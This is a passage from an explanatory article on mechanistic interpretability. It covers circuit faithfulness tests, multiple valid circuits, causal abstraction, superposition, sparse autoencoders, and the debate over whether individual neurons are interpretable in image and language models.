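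The circuits did better on more lenient tests. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four published circuits also did more damage than ablating a random set of equally many edges from outside it. The circuits clearly include edges that matter for the behaviour, even though they fall short of the ideal.

### Locating, describing and predicting

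Locating the parts that produce a behaviour, describing what each part does, and predicting what the model will do on new inputs or after an edit are three separate achievements, and each needs its own evidence. Papers on circuits often treat them as one.

| Test | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness, minimality, comparison with random circuits | Locating the parts |
| Completeness | Locating the parts, and predicting the effects of further ablations |
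| Swapping activations between inputs that share a claimed property | Describing the parts |
| Prompts of a new kind, or prompts designed from the explanation | Predicting behaviour |

Causal scrubbing can test different kinds of claim. In the parentheses study, it tested descriptions of what each head checks, by swapping activations according to those descriptions. In the induction study, it tested where the information comes from, without a description of what most of the activations mean.

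Finding a circuit does not show that its parts form a single mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested circuits in Llama-3.1-8B for addition and for identifying which object is in a given box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on its own task but −0.17 on the box task. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A researcher who saw only the mixed-prompt circuit's high scores could have mistaken two mechanisms for one.

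The study also tested prediction by changing the wording, complexity or subject of a task and checking whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. It compared 136 pairs of versions in three models. In 43 pairs, both circuits worked on the other version's prompts, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Testing it on more questions about the first object would not have revealed this drop. A separate test set with the same kind of prompt therefore guards against overfitting to particular sentences, but not against describing the circuit's function too broadly.

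Recent evaluations therefore report several measures. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores circuits in six ways, including different kinds of intervention, comparison with random circuits and transfer to other data. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows why one measure is not enough. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right answer, while a random set of similar size did hardly better than no heads at all. A larger set of 189 heads did better than the intact model. This is strong evidence that the heads can perform the task, but the circuit is not sparse, and its higher score means it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour exactly.

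A successful prediction can also leave the mechanism uncertain. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that a second mention of Mary would cause GPT-2 small to make more errors. When it made them, the S-inhibition heads also attended to that second mention. The sentences used to find the circuit had no second mention of Mary, and the original analysis did not cover how the heads would behave when the model made these errors.

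## Is there one right circuit, and do other networks share it?

The small exclusive-or network from the first section had only one way to compute its answer. We can give it another by adding two neurons that compare the inputs by subtraction:

$$u = h_1 - 2h_2, \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad \text{output} = \frac{u + v}{2}.$$

An output above 0.25 counts as "yes". For inputs of 0 or 1, both $u$ and $v$ equal 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Setting either to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.5 in the "yes" cases, which is still above the threshold. So each half is a circuit that produces the correct answer for every input, and the two halves share no hidden neurons or edges.

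The halves no longer agree once the inputs go beyond 0 and 1:

| Inputs | $u$ | $v$ | Whole network | Only $u$ | Only $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | −1 | 1 | 0, no | −0.5, no | 0.5, yes |
| 2 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 1, yes | 0, no | 1, yes |

Each half predicts the network's answer in one row and fails in the other, so only an account that includes both is right about the whole network. The network has two circuits because we asked for a small part that is enough for the task, and two parts meet that description.

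### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many competing explanations in networks not designed to contain them. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to run every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 subnetworks gave the right answer every time.

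They then tried to explain each of the 85 as a combination of logic gates. A neuron's activation is a number, so an interpretation needs a cut-off above which it counts as true. In our example, $h_1$ is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. A cut-off of 0.5 makes it an "or" gate, and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it an "and" gate. The interpretation must also fit the neurons that come later. Reading $h_1$ as "and" fails this test, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ would then both be false for the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), even though $h_1 - 2h_2$ differs between them. In the trained network, an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit passed, or more than 45,000 in total.

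Méloux and colleagues got a similar result by working in the other direction. They started with two candidate algorithms, then copied activations between inputs to look for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' outputs.

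These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit only had to give the right answers to be counted, so some of the 85 may be other circuits with unnecessary parts added. But choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a network is enough for that purpose, but understanding how the network actually works requires stricter criteria.

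### Different subgraphs for the same computation

Language models have far too many subgraphs to enumerate, but researchers can repeat a search and check whether the results agree. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with ACDC on a copying task. Each prompt contains a five-token phrase, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and the phrase again, and the model has to predict the target. All the tokens in a prompt were about equally common in the model's training text. The researchers ran the search on four frequency bands and a mixture of all four, with three samples of each, in five models from the public Pythia family, which gave 75 circuits.

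They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit that carried over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

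Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than repeated circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In all but the smallest model, circuits for rare tokens were also larger. Taken alone, these results might suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

The last column of the table, however, suggests that edges unique to one condition are not specialised for it. For each model, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that all five conditions shared, added the edges unique to one condition and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, these extra edges raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own condition and by 0.73 on the others. Edges specialised for rare tokens, for example, should have helped much less with common ones. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions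 recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy.

The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the swap worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. The swap could therefore work because the models represent answers in the same way, even if they find them differently.

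To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other recalling a memorised pairing of tokens. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

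ACDC can return different circuits for the same computation because it tends to keep only one of two redundant edges, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps. In Pythia-1.4B, only about a quarter of the edges in a circuit appeared in all three runs on the same band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other runs' prompts as on its own.

The circuits are not always interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common tokens, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for common tokens being smaller. They also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so they could have missed differences between positions. They could not determine whether the model contains several complete pathways or one redundant mechanism that ACDC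 cuts down in different ways.

In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, circuits with different edges also worked across bands. However, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger there, so that size difference may be specific to copying.

### One circuit for different computations

Conversely, a single circuit can contain more than one mechanism. The combined circuit for addition and finding objects in boxes, described in the previous section, had high faithfulness on both tasks, even though the separate circuit for each task did not work on the other task's prompts.

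The amount of overlap between two circuits does not settle whether they are the same mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits for different versions of the same task. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. Yet the interchangeable copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B overlapped by only 0.37. These figures come from different models and search methods, so they are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to expect a general cut-off above which two circuits count as the same mechanism.

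Rai, Geva and Yao suggest sorting the prompts before searching for circuits. Their program scores every edge for each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores and finds a separate circuit for each group. They tested it on GPT-2 small with a mixture of indirect object sentences and repeated sequences, and it formed seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task.

Grouping was less reliable within a single task. The researchers focused on the seven pairs of versions for which neither version's circuit worked on the other's prompts. At least 87% of the prompts went into groups dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random groups. But the groups' circuits divided clearly by version in only four of the seven pairs, and random groups showed some division in two of them. For the remaining pairs of versions, the program's groups were not consistently more informative than random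 ones. The researchers also set the number of groups to form within a task, a number that someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know.

### When a network implements an algorithm

Instead of comparing subgraphs with each other, researchers can compare a network with an explicit algorithm. Causal abstraction provides a criterion for this. A network implements an algorithm if one can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a state in the network has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. In symbols,

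$$\tau(\text{network after change } i) = \text{algorithm after change } \omega(i),$$

where $\tau$ translates states and $\omega$ translates changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose this as a general account of what it means for a system, such as a brain or a neural network, to carry out a computation.

Suppose a network receives four objects and has to say whether the relation between the first two (same or different) is also the relation between the last two. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

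$$A = [a = b], \qquad B = [c = d], \qquad \text{answer} = [A = B].$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network receives two matching pairs, so that $A = B = 1$ and the answer is "yes". We then replace the part of its activations that supposedly represents $A$ with the same part from a run in which $a$ and $b$ differed. The algorithm now has $A = 0$ and $B = 1$, so the network should switch to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

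Trained networks rarely keep $A$ in one group of neurons and $B$ in another. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function $\varphi$ to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates and convert the result back with $\varphi^{-1}$. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to reveal the two variables in a network trained on this task, although no grouping of the original neurons had worked.

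The criterion becomes nearly empty if $\varphi$ can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task then counts as implemented by every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. This is true of all finite texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
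3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The result holds because a sufficiently complex $\varphi$ can act as a lookup table that contains the algorithm, whatever the network itself does. By the second condition, a layer's activations identify the input, so $\varphi$ can calculate the values of the algorithm's variables and write them into separate coordinates. A swap creates a new combination of coordinates, which $\varphi^{-1}$ can map to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

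Experiments showed that programs can learn such functions in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia models represent the order of the names in indirect object sentences. With a complex $\varphi$, they achieved nearly perfect accuracy on a model with 410 million parameters at every stage of training, and even before training began. The model could not do the task until about step 3,000. They also matched the algorithm to fully trained models too small to learn the task. With a linear $\varphi$, accuracy tracked the large model's ability much more closely.

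### What could justify restricting the mapping

Allowing only simple functions, such as rotations, is the obvious response, but it assumes something about how networks represent information, which is part of what the analysis was supposed to find out. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that use the direction of an activation vector to store a symbol's identity and the vector's magnitude to store the symbol's position. A method restricted to linear functions could miss such a variable. They knew of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model, so the restriction may be reasonable for those models, but it isn't logically required.

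Geiger and colleagues accept that, under the unrestricted definition, networks implement far more algorithms than anyone would want to use as explanations. They think a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in untested cases. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces, and we explain this with the variables $A$ and $B$. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we expect the same method to work for pairs of arrows. A mapping that only lists the cases already tested gives no reason to expect this.

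On this view, the restriction to simple functions is justified if the resulting mappings still work on new kinds of input. The experiments with complex mappings support this test. When Sutter and colleagues fitted $\varphi$ on sentences with one set of names, it generalised to new sentences with those names but had low accuracy on sentences with a different set.

Better predictions would still not guarantee a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues mapped groups of neurons directly to logic gates, without first transforming the activations, and still found many matches. In the exclusive-or network at the start of this section, $u$ and $v$ both have simple interpretations. New inputs show that neither is the whole mechanism, but no restriction on $\varphi$ would single out one of them as the right circuit.

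### Similar circuits in different models

Two networks can implement the same algorithm with different components, and components with the same role in the two networks can have different weights. The evidence for the universality claim in *Zoom In* therefore depends on whether one compares algorithms, components or weights.

Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in several image classifiers, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks, and in models trained to classify places instead of objects. The detailed study of weights covers only InceptionV1. Other models may assemble their curve detectors from lines and smaller curves, as InceptionV1 does, but similar responses alone do not show that they share this circuit.

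Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithms and the types of head involved stayed largely the same, including for indirect object identification, but the components' locations and exact connections varied. A different head could take over a function while the overall algorithm remained. The models had similar architectures and training data, which makes this weaker evidence about language models in general. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the study compared whole heads and did not test whether the differences between circuits affected what they computed.

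### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where $10 + 4 = 2$. Small transformers can learn it by placing each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$. Here $p$ is the number at which counting starts again, and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get from these positions to the sum.

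In the clock method, the network multiplies coordinates to add the two angles, using identities such as

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b).$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a logit proportional to $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

In the pizza method, the network instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

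$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint lies along half the required angle (or directly opposite it), so doubling its angle gives the sum. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 points towards 2, and doubling that angle gives 4. The logit is now proportional to

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(\omega(a+b-c)).$$

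The extra factor distinguishes the methods. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The factor is therefore zero, and the pizza method gives no information at this frequency, while the clock method still gives 2. A network can avoid this by using several frequencies at once, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency need not be opposite at another.

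Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock method, while those with attention fixed to be uniform tended to learn the pizza method. Some networks ran several methods in parallel. Even for a task this simple, the architecture can affect which algorithm a network learns. The clock and pizza methods differ in detail but are similar at a coarser level of description, because both use circles and favour the answer $c$ that maximises $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$.

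In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks trained on a class of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. They concluded that the networks learned solutions from a common family, but that which one a network learned depended on its random initial weights. For modular addition, this means that two networks may both use circles but with different frequencies, so their specific features and weights differ.

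### After conversion to a diffusion model

Researchers can also change how a trained model works and see which parts of its circuits remain. Kong and colleagues compared two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, with the diffusion models Dream and DiffuLLaMA. Other researchers had made these diffusion models by training the two ordinary models further. A diffusion language model fills in masked tokens over several steps and can use text on both sides of a gap.

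Two of the tasks, identifying an indirect object and giving a later year, depend mainly on earlier text. The other two, writing a sum that reaches a target number and filling in a missing phrase, depend on the whole sequence. The table compares the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model. The average layer is weighted by the scores, so a lower average means the important connections are earlier in the network.

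| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Target number | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The shift to earlier layers on the last two tasks is more convincing than the differences in overlap. It occurred in both pairs of models and persisted when Kong and colleagues kept between 50 and 1,000 edges. Ablating the early-layer structures also harmed performance on the target-number task more than ablating the late-layer ones. The overlap figures are less consistent. For Qwen and Dream, overlap was higher on the missing-phrase task than on the indirect object task, even though the shift was much larger on the missing-phrase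 task.

Dream began with Qwen's weights, and some edges stayed important after its further training. Ablating the edges that the two models shared for indirect objects reduced accuracy to 28%, while ablating the same number of edges that they did not share left it at about 92%. This shows that components can survive further training, but it doesn't show that separately trained networks would develop the same ones.

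Kong and colleagues found differences in which edges scored highly and where those edges were, but this does not establish whether the algorithms changed, because the copying experiments in Pythia show that different edges can carry out the same computation. They also used only prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly, about 20% of the total for the target-number task. The conversion changed the training data, the objective and the way the model generates text together, so the study's results don't show which of these moved the computation to earlier layers.

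## Neurons or learned features as the parts of a circuit

A network's circuits can look orderly or tangled depending on which parts one uses to draw them. Studies of vision models have mostly used neurons, while studies of language models have mostly used attention heads and whole MLP layers. The choice matters because a neuron can have several unrelated meanings. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron with five such meanings connected to another with five. The single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and its value doesn't show which of these the network uses.

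### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for something that cats and cars share, but the images they generated to excite the neuron showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

One explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons or dimensions, in overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues proposed it because of a circuit in the middle of InceptionV1. One neuron in the circuit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer had no separate car detector, and the car neuron instead fed several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves space, because a later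 layer can still distinguish cars from dogs without a separate car neuron, as long as the two rarely appear together.

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes this kind of sharing possible. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Even two dimensions can hold three features, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

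$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

When only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can compare them with each direction by multiplying entry by entry and adding, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the layer detects the right features at half their strength. When all three are present, the activations cancel to zero and the layer detects nothing. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent most of the time.

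A network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose two neurons output $a + b$ and $a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only as many features as neurons, and half the sum of the two activations gives $a$ exactly. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also distinguishes the two. It cites an estimate of how hard neurons are to explain, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. Only 5,203 of these explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation.

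### Replacing neurons with learned features

If features lie along directions that don't match the neurons, researchers have to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns them from a large sample of activations. It rewrites a list of activations $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),$$

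where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is its activation. In the simplest version, every $d_i$ has length 1, and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ and the number of features, which is usually several times the number of neurons.

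A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. With sparse autoencoders before and after an MLP layer, the layer's neurons still lie between the two sets of features. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so researchers can compute the connection strengths between transcoder features from the weights alone.

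Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. In the layer mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch that contains the ten known curve neurons, with eight features for every neuron. Some of the learned features closely matched those ten neurons, and others responded to drawn curves at orientations between theirs. Some neurons that responded to more than one thing also split into separate features. For example, a neuron that had seemed to detect boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

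These results show that the layer contains information about curves that no single neuron isolates, but not that the network has a definite number of missing curve detectors. If the layer represents orientation as a continuous loop, as Fel and colleagues argue, a larger autoencoder could produce more detectors for intermediate orientations. Gorton also presents the features as examples rather than a systematic survey.

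In 2024, Marks and colleagues used learned features as the nodes of circuits in language models and called the results sparse feature circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* follows their procedure for subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". Each of 300 training examples pairs a sentence with one whose subject differs in grammatical number. Integrated gradients score each feature by its effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms, and the highest-scoring features form the circuit. The researchers then test the circuit's faithfulness on 40 new pairs. Unlike a circuit of whole layers, a feature circuit can separate the subject's number from that of a nearby noun.

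### What a second network costs

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces activations exactly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite an attempt to replace the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute. Sparse feature circuits include the reconstruction error as a node. If that node matters, part of the circuit is unexplained, but if researchers leave it out, the circuit describes a less capable model than the original.

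The features also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. Gorton's autoencoder split one of InceptionV1's double curve neurons into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty weight $\lambda$. The double feature became weaker and the two single ones became stronger. A circuit built from the original features would have included a node that was partly due to the choice of $\lambda$.

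The features also depend on how many the autoencoder can learn. A feature for dogs in a small autoencoder may split into features for several breeds in a larger one. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that a more specific feature covers, so the dog feature might not activate for poodles. To follow a circuit through a model's training, researchers also have to train more autoencoders or adapt existing ones as the model changes.

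Autoencoders and transcoders assume that a feature is a direction and that its intensity is the distance along that direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a vector that steers common language models towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so they may not resemble the activations that ordinary text produces. But they show that a model can process points along one direction in very different ways, which a single feature activation would not capture.

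### The case for neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that many earlier comparisons had underestimated neurons because they used the MLP layer's output to represent them. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce the output it adds to the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which gives individual activations a special role, but the multiplication mixes them together. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from outputs.

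Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with their modified backward pass, mentioned earlier. With about 200 neurons, the circuits reproduced the agreement behaviour almost completely, and ablating those neurons almost eliminated it. These circuits were as sparse as those made from learned features. However, agreement is a simple behaviour, and the main comparison used only one published set of autoencoders.

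They also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important neurons, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing any of the other groups also changed the model's top answer, except for the group representing the general idea of a state. This is good evidence that neurons can represent intermediate steps. But the researchers chose these 23 by hand, and they say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

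*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes a broader argument. It rejects the interpretation that dog neurons store the car feature in the car circuit Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. If they did, some later neuron should recover the feature from their combined activity. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this, and that the connections were ordinary generalisation and composition. The group published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else.

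Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99–100% were in the new version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broad categories, such as cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the smallest versions should instead have had neurons that each responded to unrelated things.

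This is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons is not the main cause of InceptionV1's confusing last layer. It applies less directly to language models, which must represent far more than an image classifier's categories. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons are a worse basis than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) in AlexNet, an older image classifier. The cause could be AlexNet's old architecture, as Cammarata's account of InceptionV1 would suggest, or a more general problem with neurons.

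For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The word "pole" refers to the sign of an activation. Many recent models use gated neurons, which compute

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

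where $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights. SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones, so it acts as a gate. When the gate is open, $u \cdot x$ can still have either sign, and positive and negative activations can mean different things.

Counting a neuron's two poles (its positive and negative activations) separately makes neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons would. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main function, only 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and those two functions could still differ. Both poles act through the same outgoing weights, but with opposite effects.

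Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its triggers unrelated. In other cases, the tools made a neuron look polysemantic. One neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the software analysed only earlier text, while the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

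Related jobs are also less of a problem for circuits than unrelated ones, since "diy" and "do it yourself" will often need the same connections. But almost any two things are related in some way, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. The estimate is therefore best treated as rough.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion by examining what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it contributes the name "John", because the software is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time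 or less. A neuron could still contribute one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Cammarata's co-workers at the interpretability company Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts of each layer and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

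Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Telling activating text from random text is a fairly easy test, though, and a description as broad as "chemistry" might pass it for a neuron that responds only to acids. They acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic and that the descriptions work best for strong activations.

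All the sparsity figures came from one model. In a replication on 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed. In all four families of dense models, meaning models without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed for each token rose:

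| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may arise because the limit is a percentage of each model's loss. If a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one 2.0, a 2.9% rise allows the small model an extra 0.087 but the large one only 0.058, so the large model's predictions have to stay closer to the original ones. That probably can't account for a twentyfold increase.

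The replication also qualifies the result for Goodfire's model. Each of the model's layers has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the proportion of neurons kept under the same rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

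These results are consistent with Cammarata's 90%, because a model could use 286,000 neurons for one token even if each neuron had a single clear function. But even then, nobody could read a circuit with hundreds of thousands of parts. A circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller, because it only has to explain the difference between two answers and not the whole prediction. The circuit for verb agreement, for example, has 200 neurons.

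### Training models to have simple circuits

Researchers can train a model whose neurons have few connections, instead of looking for the right parts in an existing model. The small circuits mentioned earlier, from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, were found in models trained this way. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained the models on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

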